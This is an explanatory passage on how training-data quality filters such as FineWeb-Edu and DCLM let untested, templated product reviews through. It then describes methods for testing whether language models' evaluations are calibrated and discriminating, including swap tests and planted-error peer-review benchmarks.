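The filters discussed here are mainly those of FineWeb, an open English corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, as they describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They tested most of the steps with ablations, training otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates cut that to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. A classifier then selected 1.3 trillion of these for a stricter corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

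### From web address to plain text

The pipeline first checks the page's web address against a blocklist. FineWeb's list covers adult sites, so a vacuum review passes. For GPT-2, OpenAI instead kept only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. That score depends on users' votes, so an affiliate page would probably pass this filter less often.

A program then extracts the main text from the page's code. Penedo and colleagues' models did better on text from a dedicated extraction tool than on Common Crawl's own text files. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same in *DataComp-LM* with another open corpus, DCLM, where two extraction tools each raised the average score on 22 tests by at least 2.5 points.

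Extraction makes the vacuum page look more trustworthy by removing the affiliate links, the banner advertisements and often the notice that the site earns a commission, which might have made a person suspicious. The remaining text is tidy English prose, so it passes the language filter, which drops pages that are probably not in English.

### Rules about words and lines

Most corpora are filtered with simple rules that a program can check by counting. C4, a 2019 corpus, excludes lines without a final punctuation mark, and whole pages that are too short, contain a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or include a word from a list of "bad words". MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, has rules on word count, the presence of very common words and repetition. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, combines rules from both.

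FineWeb uses MassiveText's rules, most of C4's and three of its own. To find the new rules, Penedo and colleagues calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. They then tested 16 candidate rules by training models on the filtered text, and kept the three rules that helped most.

Suppose each entry on the vacuum page has a product name, three paragraphs of prose and four short lines ("Pros", "Cons", "Our verdict" and "Check price"). The page then has 80 lines, of which 50 are short.

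| FineWeb drops a page if | Threshold | Vacuum page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few lines end in punctuation | 12% or less | 37.5% |
| Repeated lines hold much of the text | 10% of characters or more | about 5% |
| Many lines have under 30 characters | 67% or more | 62.5% |

The page passes all three. Adding two more labels to each entry, such as "Specs" and "Warranty", would raise the share of short lines to 70% and get the page dropped, even though its sentences would be the same.

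Real test results are at greater risk of being discarded. A laboratory's table consists of short lines without full stops ("Short carpet: 91 g"), so a page with little else on it would fail. A mechanic's two-sentence warning about a bearing may fall below a minimum length. The three rules together removed about 22% of FineWeb's tokens and raised the average test score by about one percentage point. They are useful, but they don't measure whether a writer examined anything.

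### Why duplicate removal misses templates

Duplicate removal rarely catches templated pages, even though they share a lot of wording, because the usual methods look for pages that are nearly identical.

FineWeb's method breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences that appear on both, divided by the number that appear on either. Suppose the vacuum site also publishes "The 10 best robot vacuums". The two pages share a 300-word skeleton, and each has 700 words of its own. Counting words instead of sequences, for simplicity, their similarity is

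s = 300 / (300 + 700 + 700) = 0.18

If the skeleton is thirty ten-word sentences scattered over the page, the similarity drops to about 0.10, because a sequence that runs from a shared sentence into a different one no longer matches. FineWeb aims to catch pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75, which would require two 1,000-word pages to share about 857 words.

Comparing every pair of pages in a crawl to find duplicates would take far too long, so most teams use MinHash. A hash function assigns each five-word sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. For each page, the program records the smallest number. If a fraction *s* of the different sequences on two pages appear on both, the pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*, because each sequence is equally likely to have it. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, divided into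 14 buckets of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket.

All eight match in a given bucket with probability s⁸, and no bucket matches with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance of detection is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity of the two pages | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
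| 0.18 | about 0.001% |

The vacuum pages have roughly one chance in 70,000 of counting as duplicates. A large farm has many more pairs of pages, but a page can match another through the skeleton only if all eight of its numbers in some bucket come from the skeleton. The probability of that is about 14 × 0.3⁸, or one in 1,100. Deduplication would therefore remove fewer than ten pages, on average, from a farm of 10,000 pages with the same skeleton.

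Even fill-in-the-blank pages can get through deduplication. If two 300-word stock reports differ in every tenth word (a company's name, or "fell" for "rose"), each difference changes five of the five-word sequences being compared. The reports' similarity is about 0.33, and the chance of detecting them as duplicates is about 0.2%. Replacing every number with a zero before the comparison, as Penedo and colleagues did in one experiment on repeated lines, would catch more of the reports that differ mainly in their figures.

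Removing duplicates can also raise the share of bad pages. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, which cut the oldest ones by as much as 90%. They then trained one model on the text that remained in a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it. The remaining text was worse, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. People copy and archive good pages, so removing duplicates discards more of them than of junk pages, which may exist only once. It also misses generated reviews, because each one is unique.

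FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl snapshot, so a review page that stays online for years can enter the corpus once per snapshot. The team also tried deleting repeated lines across the whole corpus, but models trained on the result performed worse. On a templated page, that method would delete the template's fixed wording and keep the text filled into it.

### Perplexity filters

Some corpora filter by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of a page's *N* words a probability pᵢ, the page's perplexity is

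exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

CC-100, a multilingual corpus, keeps text with low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

Perplexity filtering probably favours the untested review over the tested one, because "One of the best cordless vacuums on the market today" is a string of common word sequences, whereas few texts contain "cut cat hair off the brush with scissors". But Wikipedia doesn't use phrases like "you can't go wrong", so a model trained on it will assign low probability to some sales talk. The filter could therefore keep or discard the vacuum page. FineWeb has no perplexity filter, and Li and colleagues chose a classifier for DCLM after comparing several kinds of model-based filter.

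### How the main classifiers work

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The points are cumulative. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. The third point requires the page to be coherent and introduce key concepts from school curricula, the fourth requires a clear and consistent style, and the fifth requires detailed reasoning that is easy to follow. None of the points depends on whether the claims are true or how the writer knows them.

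Running Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens would have been too expensive, so the team trained a small model to copy its scores. The small model converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculates a score from them with a linear formula. The team rounded the score to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3. When compared with Llama 3's scores rather than human ratings, the small model's decisions on held-out pages had an F1 score of 82% (F1 accounts for both missed pages and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). Hugging Face reports that the threshold removed 92% of FineWeb.

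Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, note that the small model handles at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. On the vacuum page, that covers the introduction and perhaps three of the ten entries. The page would probably score 1 or 2 and fail. If it began with 400 words on how cyclonic suction separates dust from air, the same recommendations might pass the filter. Test results that appear after the first 400 words of a real review don't affect its score. Summaries of books and papers pass more easily than product pages because they are about educational subjects from the first line.

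DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a fast, simple program that in effect gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It learned these weights by separating examples of good text from ordinary web pages. According to *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

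Both sources consist largely of direct, confident answers in plain language, and so does the vacuum page. A chatbot would answer "Which cordless vacuum should I buy?" in much the same style, also without having used a vacuum cleaner. Word pairs can capture this tone, but they contain little information about whether anyone tested the product. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a newer fastText filter whose examples of good text include the same two sources, plus textbook-style material written by language models.

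Godey and colleagues tested how much a page's format affects its score. They mixed 35 exam questions with worked answers into 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers. The questions came from three tests for language models: MMLU (many school and university subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. The researchers suggest that DCLM's classifier favours a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning. Many buying guides end with questions answered in this format, such as "Are cordless vacuums worth it?", which may raise their scores.

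The researchers trained their own classifier on Llama 3.1's ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, and it did not push the exam questions up much. Accuracy and depth seem closer to what a filter against pseudo-analysis would need, but Llama 3.1 had to rate them from the text alone, and an empty review with correct specifications gives it little reason to lower its ratings.

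### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

If a classifier measured only a page's content, changing the style would not change the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random FineWeb pages. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar Nvidia classifiers trained on scores from other language models.

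| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Low-scoring pages that reach 3 after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Average scores rose only modestly, but a few percent of a crawl is a lot of text. Rewriting also raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in all 26 subject areas tested, with 20,000 pages sampled from each.

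One example is a first-hand review of a cup of tea. The reviewer picked the chocolate chips out of the filter, steeped the leaves three times and noticed that the last mouthfuls were sweeter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave this review 0.52. A rewritten version with the same facts, in which "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and is enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it suggests that the informal first-person style in which people usually report their experience can keep a page out of the dataset.

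Part of the increase may be legitimate. Under the scoring prompt, pages score higher for clear organisation, and a rewritten page may be easier to learn from. To check whether the labels were too high, the researchers asked students to score 100 pages with the same prompt, three students to a page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had chosen pages with especially large score changes, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, some of the overscoring seems to come from the language model that supplies the labels, and a small model that copies those labels will reproduce it.

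Some developers now rewrite web pages before training on them, and a corpus builder who scores the rewritten pages will probably get inflated results.

### Which formats survive

The best evidence on how filters treat reviews comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The researchers wrote the definitions by hand, had a large language model label 100,000 pages, and trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. They then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens, already filtered by rules and stripped of duplicates.

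"Listicle" covers top-10 lists and similar articles, including the vacuum page. "User review" means reviews that users post on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor. The researchers selected the 30 billion tokens that each quality classifier scored highest and compared their mix of formats with that of the original data.

| Format | Share of corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
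| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam or ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Both classifiers cut spam and product pages, which must remove some pseudo-analysis, but they keep a larger share of listicles than of user reviews. Each selection kept 15% of the text, so a format's survival rate is 15% times its share of the selected text, divided by its share of the original text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 14% of listicle text and 1.6% of user review text, while DCLM's keeps 15% and 9%.

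A filter that keeps listicles at about eight times the rate of user reviews probably raises the share of pseudo-analysis among the evaluations that remain. User reviews are mostly by people who at least claim to have bought the product or eaten the meal, while untested recommendations usually come as top-10 lists. These categories are only rough proxies, since some user reviews are fake and many listicles are jokes or travel tips by people who made the trip. The format classifier also makes mistakes. It matched the large model on about 92% of the pages where that model was confident.

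Forum posts contain many of the terse expert remarks that a buyer would want, but FineWeb-Edu's classifier roughly halves the share of comment sections. DCLM's classifier increases it by half. Penedo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the reduction in FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 29.9 on Reddit text, compared with 23.8 for a model trained on FineWeb, so it was worse at predicting how people write there.

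Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They reproduced each filter's mix but chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format. Models trained on these pages got 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 35% of the gain from DCLM's. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from having more science and fewer shopping pages, and little of it from picking the better of two similar pages, so its success on benchmarks is weak evidence that it can tell a good vacuum review from an empty one. More of the benefit from DCLM's classifier comes from choosing among pages of the same kind, but the experiment doesn't show which differences it responds to.

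The researchers also used 512 small models to predict which mix of formats would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The predicted mix had almost no user reviews and nearly twice the original share of listicles. The increase in listicles may be noise, because the mixes predicted for each test alone had a smaller share of them than the original corpus. The share of user reviews fell in all three mixes. A team that tunes its data to these tests may end up with a corpus that has hardly any first-hand accounts of how a purchase turned out.

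### What a classifier's score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a high score need not mean that a page resembles the good examples. A classifier that separates good examples from ordinary web pages ranks a page *x* by the ratio

(probability of x among the good examples) / (probability of x among ordinary pages)

A page can therefore score well because its kind is rare on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web, and another makes up 0.1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the web. The ratios of the first share to the second are 2 and 10, so the second kind ranks higher, although it is twenty times rarer among the good examples.

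The researchers trained small models on text filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on a test of school science. But with most of the sets, as filtering became stricter, the models got better and then worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, strict filtering left a model worse at this than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that such filters work mainly by removing text typical of the low-quality web, and that the "quality" they measure is close to similarity of style or subject. A fluent page without advertising, broken formatting or spelling mistakes has little of the noise these filters remove.

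DCLM trained its quality classifier to distinguish good examples, mostly chatbot text, from ordinary web pages crawled before 2023, when the web contained hardly any chatbot text. The classifier therefore probably gives chatbot style a high score. If a team applies it to a 2026 crawl, where about a quarter of the longer pages contain AI text, it may select for those pages. Retraining it with recent web pages as the ordinary examples would weaken the effect, since chatbot style would be common in both sets of examples.

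Hugging Face looked for signs of AI text in FineWeb by counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note", in each snapshot. Their frequency was roughly constant until the snapshot from spring 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these phrases too, and much AI text contains none of them, so the count can show that AI text is increasing but not how much there is. Models trained on the most recent snapshots did well on benchmarks, so Hugging Face concluded that the new text does no drastic harm. But those benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so they would not show whether a model had learned to praise a product, such as a vacuum cleaner, without evidence.

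### In defence of the filters

The filters improve benchmark scores, as their builders intended. In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb, and 57% on the science test ARC, compared with 46%. Li and colleagues found that the choice of classifier alone could move a model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on their final corpus reached 64% on MMLU, close to models trained with several times as much computing. Nobody designed these filters to judge whether a reviewer was sincere, so it would be unfair to call them broken for not doing it.

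Quality filters remove a lot of pseudo-analysis because they remove a lot of everything. But developers usually train a model on a fixed number of tokens, so the model's exposure depends on the share of pseudo-analysis in the filtered corpus, not on the amount removed.

Better filters may produce models that score lower on benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training data, at least as measured by their benchmarks. Godey and colleagues filtered for good writing instead of educational value. A language model acting as judge preferred the text their models produced, but the models lagged on benchmarks. A filter that favours evidence of testing could also lower scores, and developers who compete on benchmarks would have little reason to accept that.

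### An audit with 500 pages

A team can find out what its own filters do to reviews with about 50 hours of annotators' time.

1. Extract the text of a raw snapshot and, before applying any other filter, draw 500 pages that evaluate something, each from a different site. Title words and propella-1 labels help to find candidates, as in the prevalence sample. Include forum posts and blogs, or the sample will miss most of the terse experts.
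2. Have two annotators label each page as real, empty or unclear with the rubric. Give them access to the original page and a few others from the same site, but not to any filter's score.
3. Run every filter on all 500 pages, including those that an earlier filter rejected, and record the results separately. For duplicate removal, look up each page in the full snapshot, because 500 pages from different sites will rarely match one another.
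4. For each filter, calculate the share of real reviews that survive and the share of empty ones.

Suppose the sample has 200 real and 300 empty reviews, and a classifier keeps 20 of the real ones (10%) and 60 of the empty ones (20%). The share of empty reviews then rises from 60% to 75%. The ten-percentage-point difference between the keep rates has a 95% margin of error of about six points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

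A very strict filter might keep only ten of the 500 pages, which is too few to compare. In that case, it is better to use the scores to calculate how often a randomly chosen empty review outscores a randomly chosen real one. A result near 50% means the classifier does not separate the two kinds, and a result well above 50% means it tends to score empty reviews higher.

Subject matter can distort the comparison. If most of the real reviews are about telescopes and most of the empty ones are about vacuum cleaners, an educational classifier will score the real ones higher because of their topic. The team can use WebOrganizer's public classifiers to compare pages within the same topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz kept the facts and changed the style, and an editor can also do the reverse by taking 50 real reviews and replacing every first-hand observation with a line from the manufacturer's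 specifications, while keeping the length, headings and tone. If the scores hardly change, the classifier does not respond to evidence of testing, and a stricter threshold will not help.

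## Testing whether a model's evaluations deserve their confidence

Language models can now do expert work when the answer is easy to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the error was in the expert's solution.

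A judgment of a book or a vacuum cleaner can rarely be checked against a correct answer, and models seem weaker on tasks of that sort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models for the nonprofit METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff reportedly considered none of them useful.

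These results suggest that models are worse at judging than at calculating, but they do not show whether models are also overconfident.

### Three failures to keep apart

Suppose a model judges 100 vacuum cleaners, of which a laboratory has found 50 good and 50 bad. The model is miscalibrated if it says it is 90% sure of its verdicts but only 70% of them are right. It has weak discrimination if its verdicts barely differ between good machines and bad ones. If it recommends 45 of the good machines and 40 of the bad ones, its discrimination is

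P(recommend | good) − P(recommend | bad) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A perfect judge would score 1. A score of 0 means that the verdict doesn't depend on the product, as in pure pseudo-analysis.

A correct verdict can also come with a generic reason. The model may warn against a machine whose motor burns out, but explain only that it "may not suit every household". A buyer can't check that reason, and the model could attach it to any product.

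A model can have one of these problems without the others. If it recommended all 100 machines with 50% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. A team therefore has to measure all three.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers usually ask the model to state a percentage with each verdict, and then group verdicts with similar percentages. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

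calibration error = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score works on single verdicts. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with 70%.

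| Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Part of calibration error | Sum of squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 = 15.0 |
| 70% | 26 of 40 (65%) | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49 = 9.2 |
| Total | 68 of 100 | | 0.14 | 24.2 |

The calibration error is 0.14 and the Brier score is 0.242. The model would have done better on both measures by putting 68% on every verdict, which would have given a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.218.

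A constant 68% doesn't help a buyer decide which verdicts to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this weakness in calibration error, which is zero for any model that always states its own average accuracy. The Brier score also penalises confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes. In the example, correcting the model's overconfidence by reading its "90%" as 70% and its "70%" as 65% would give a Brier score of 0.217, almost the same as for the constant, because the model's confidence contained hardly any information about which verdicts were right.

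Small samples can mislead. The first group's gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the overconfidence is probably real. The second group's gap of five points has a margin of about 15 and could easily be chance. Comparing two models requires at least several hundred verdicts.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for 15 recent models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. Two models beat the only human tester, whose score is weak evidence of how people in general would do. Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned longer, but newer models did not always improve on older ones.

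The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could do well on them and still be overconfident about products or arguments. A bad score is not enough to identify the cause, because post-training can also change calibration.

### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures need someone to decide which verdicts were right. There are several ways to do that, and each has a serious weakness.

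| Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Laboratory tests of products | They cover few products, and a short test misses faults that take years to appear |
| Later results of research ideas | A good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly |
| A panel of experts | Experts disagree, and they overlook things |
| Forecasts of events that have since happened | They exist only for questions with a clear outcome, and one outcome says little about whether 80% was the right confidence |
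| Flaws planted in something sound | They may be unlike the flaws that occur naturally |

The model may also have read the published results in training. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, many of which depend on formulas from specialist papers. The researchers concluded that leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. A model may also have memorised a well-known laboratory's verdict on a vacuum cleaner, so the test should use products and papers that appeared after the model's training data ends.

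Expert panels can be wrong, even though they seem the natural standard for book reviews and arguments. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors in papers and still recommended acceptance. The physicists discovered their own mistakes because they could redo their calculations, but a panel that misjudges a book will rarely find out. Panel members should therefore give their verdicts separately, so that the team can see how often they disagree before it counts a model's disagreement as an error.

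### Predicting which research ideas will work

Research ideas are a useful test case because someone eventually tries them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models read a research goal and two competing ideas, then predicted which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The researchers attributed this partly to how they had used the models, and argued that models need training to make such predictions.

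*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results, collected from 724 benchmark leaderboards. The researchers also tested whether paraphrasing the ideas, or changing their length or order, would mislead the trained models, and found them robust. That check is worth copying because a model could otherwise score well by picking the longer description.

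Scoring forecasts against later outcomes can also favor vague ones. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a field's papers up to a certain date and propose up to five ideas. A judge model then looked for matches in later papers. Across 624 rounds, the small model Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, while Qwen2.5's successor, Qwen3.5, scored lower than GPT-4.1. When the researchers had the ideas assessed without reference to what came true, Qwen2.5's were broader. Broad ideas are easier to match, but the researchers could not say how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from this. A stock page that predicts "continued volatility" has the same advantage, so a team that scores forecasts should decide in advance how specific they have to be.

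### The swap test

A swap test avoids much of the difficulty of establishing right answers. The tester changes one decisive fact about an object, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the model's verdict and reasons change. People only have to agree that the change makes the object much worse, so nobody has to know exactly how good it is.

For the imaginary Halden V6, the tester could give the model three weeks of test notes in four versions, each in a fresh conversation:

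1. The motor runs normally throughout.
2. The motor burns out on the ninth day.
3. The motor runs normally, but the dust container is blue instead of grey.
4. The notes are missing, and only the name, price and specifications remain.

For each version, the model gives a verdict, its confidence as a percentage, and the fact that mattered most. The verdict should change between versions 1 and 2 and stay the same between 1 and 3. In version 4 the model may still lean one way, since a price and a specification sheet are some evidence, but its confidence should drop. If it is as confident in version 4 as in version 1, it is judging the way people do when they review products they haven't tested.

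Comparing versions 1 and 2 can turn out in four ways.

| Verdict | Stated reason | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | Names the motor | The evaluation depends on the evidence |
| Changes | Generic | The fact had an effect, but the reader can't see which fact it was |
| Stays the same | Names the motor | The model found the fault and gave it too little weight |
| Stays the same | Generic | The text would fit any vacuum cleaner |

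A model's answer can differ from one run to the next, so each version needs several runs. Suppose that over 100 products the verdict changes 70 times after a decisive edit and 8 times after an irrelevant one. The difference of 62 percentage points is a better summary than 70%, because some of the 70 changes would have happened anyway.

The decisive fact should not be too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) describes a first attempt at planting errors in papers, which failed because the errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. Models would probably catch a burned-out motor in the first line of the notes just as easily. A better test would be a table in which the runtime falls from 22 minutes to 9 halfway down.

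### Swapped research plans

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, ran what amounts to a swap test on machine-learning research. They took papers that leading conferences had singled out for presentation and had language models write up one experiment from each as a plan. The models then edited each plan to introduce one flaw, such as a metric that doesn't match the claim, or test data that leaks into training. The median plan was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. The researchers removed the pairs of original and edited plans that were easy for a group of models, which left 1,858 pairs.

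The model under test saw both plans and had to pick the sounder one. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the original both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5 got credit on 77.9% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 got credit on only 43%, although it was right in about 66% of single comparisons, so showing it each pair only once would have made its judgment look much better.

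People usually ask a model about one object, without a flawed version to compare it with. The researchers imitated this by having models score each plan alone from 0 to 100, then checking whether the original got a higher average score than the flawed version. Guessing would be right half the time. Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in single side-by-side comparisons.

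Some of the answers counted as model errors are probably errors in the benchmark. People with graduate training in the field checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from this that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and consequential. The checkers rejected about a third of the pairs they checked that three strong models had all failed. The difficulty filter also lowers the scores. But real research plans can be harder to judge than the benchmark's, because they may have several flaws that interact and they come without a clean copy for comparison. The checkers knew that one plan in each pair had a planted flaw, so their answers don't show how well experts would do unaided.

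When a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders, a second model checked whether the first model's explanation named the planted flaw. The more capable models named it in over 86% of these cases, so generic reasons were not the main problem. But seeing both plans side by side draws attention to their differences, and explanations may well be vaguer when a model scores a single plan.

When models chose the flawed plan, they had often mentioned the right issue and then dismissed it. Some excused the flaw because it was common practice in the field. Others preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific, or because it disclosed the shortcut that ruined it. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, telling the model that one plan contained a flaw improved its accuracy, and naming the type of flaw improved it further. The models could evidently recognise many of these flaws but did not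 give them enough weight when asked only which plan was sounder.

Several models also reported less confidence when the original plan came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence every time, so readers could not use its stated confidence to tell firm verdicts from doubtful ones.

### Planted errors in whole papers

Peer review is a harder test than comparing two plans because the reviewer has to find the flaw first. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) introduced flaws into the research logic of nearly 150 full papers and checked whether AI-written reviews changed in response. The AI reviewers available at the time failed to detect the flaws.

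Newer systems detect many errors, but the number depends heavily on the model and the instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each paper had a clean copy and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the results. They tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which checks equations and numbers with software and has to read the cited papers.

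| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

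The one-sentence instruction asked for a report like one a journal referee would write, and the detailed instructions ran to 978 lines. The researchers also gave both to Claude Code, a version of Opus 4.7 that can run programs and download papers. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 longer scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found 61% of the errors. With the single sentence, it read each paper and wrote its report without running any such script, and found 29%. A low score on a test like this may therefore reflect what the model does by default, so a team should try detailed instructions before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

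Two small models adapted for reviewing had the worst results. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, yet it found only 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning. Finished reviews contain the reviewer's conclusions but little of the checking behind them, so a model could learn from them how to write a review without learning how to check a paper. The model's small size may also explain the failure, and the study doesn't report a score for the same model before it was trained on reviews.

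Litvak's final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, they might have reported only the results that suited them. Untested reviews have the same kind of gap. Seven cases are few, but they are a good reason to include version 4 of the swap test, where the evidence is missing.

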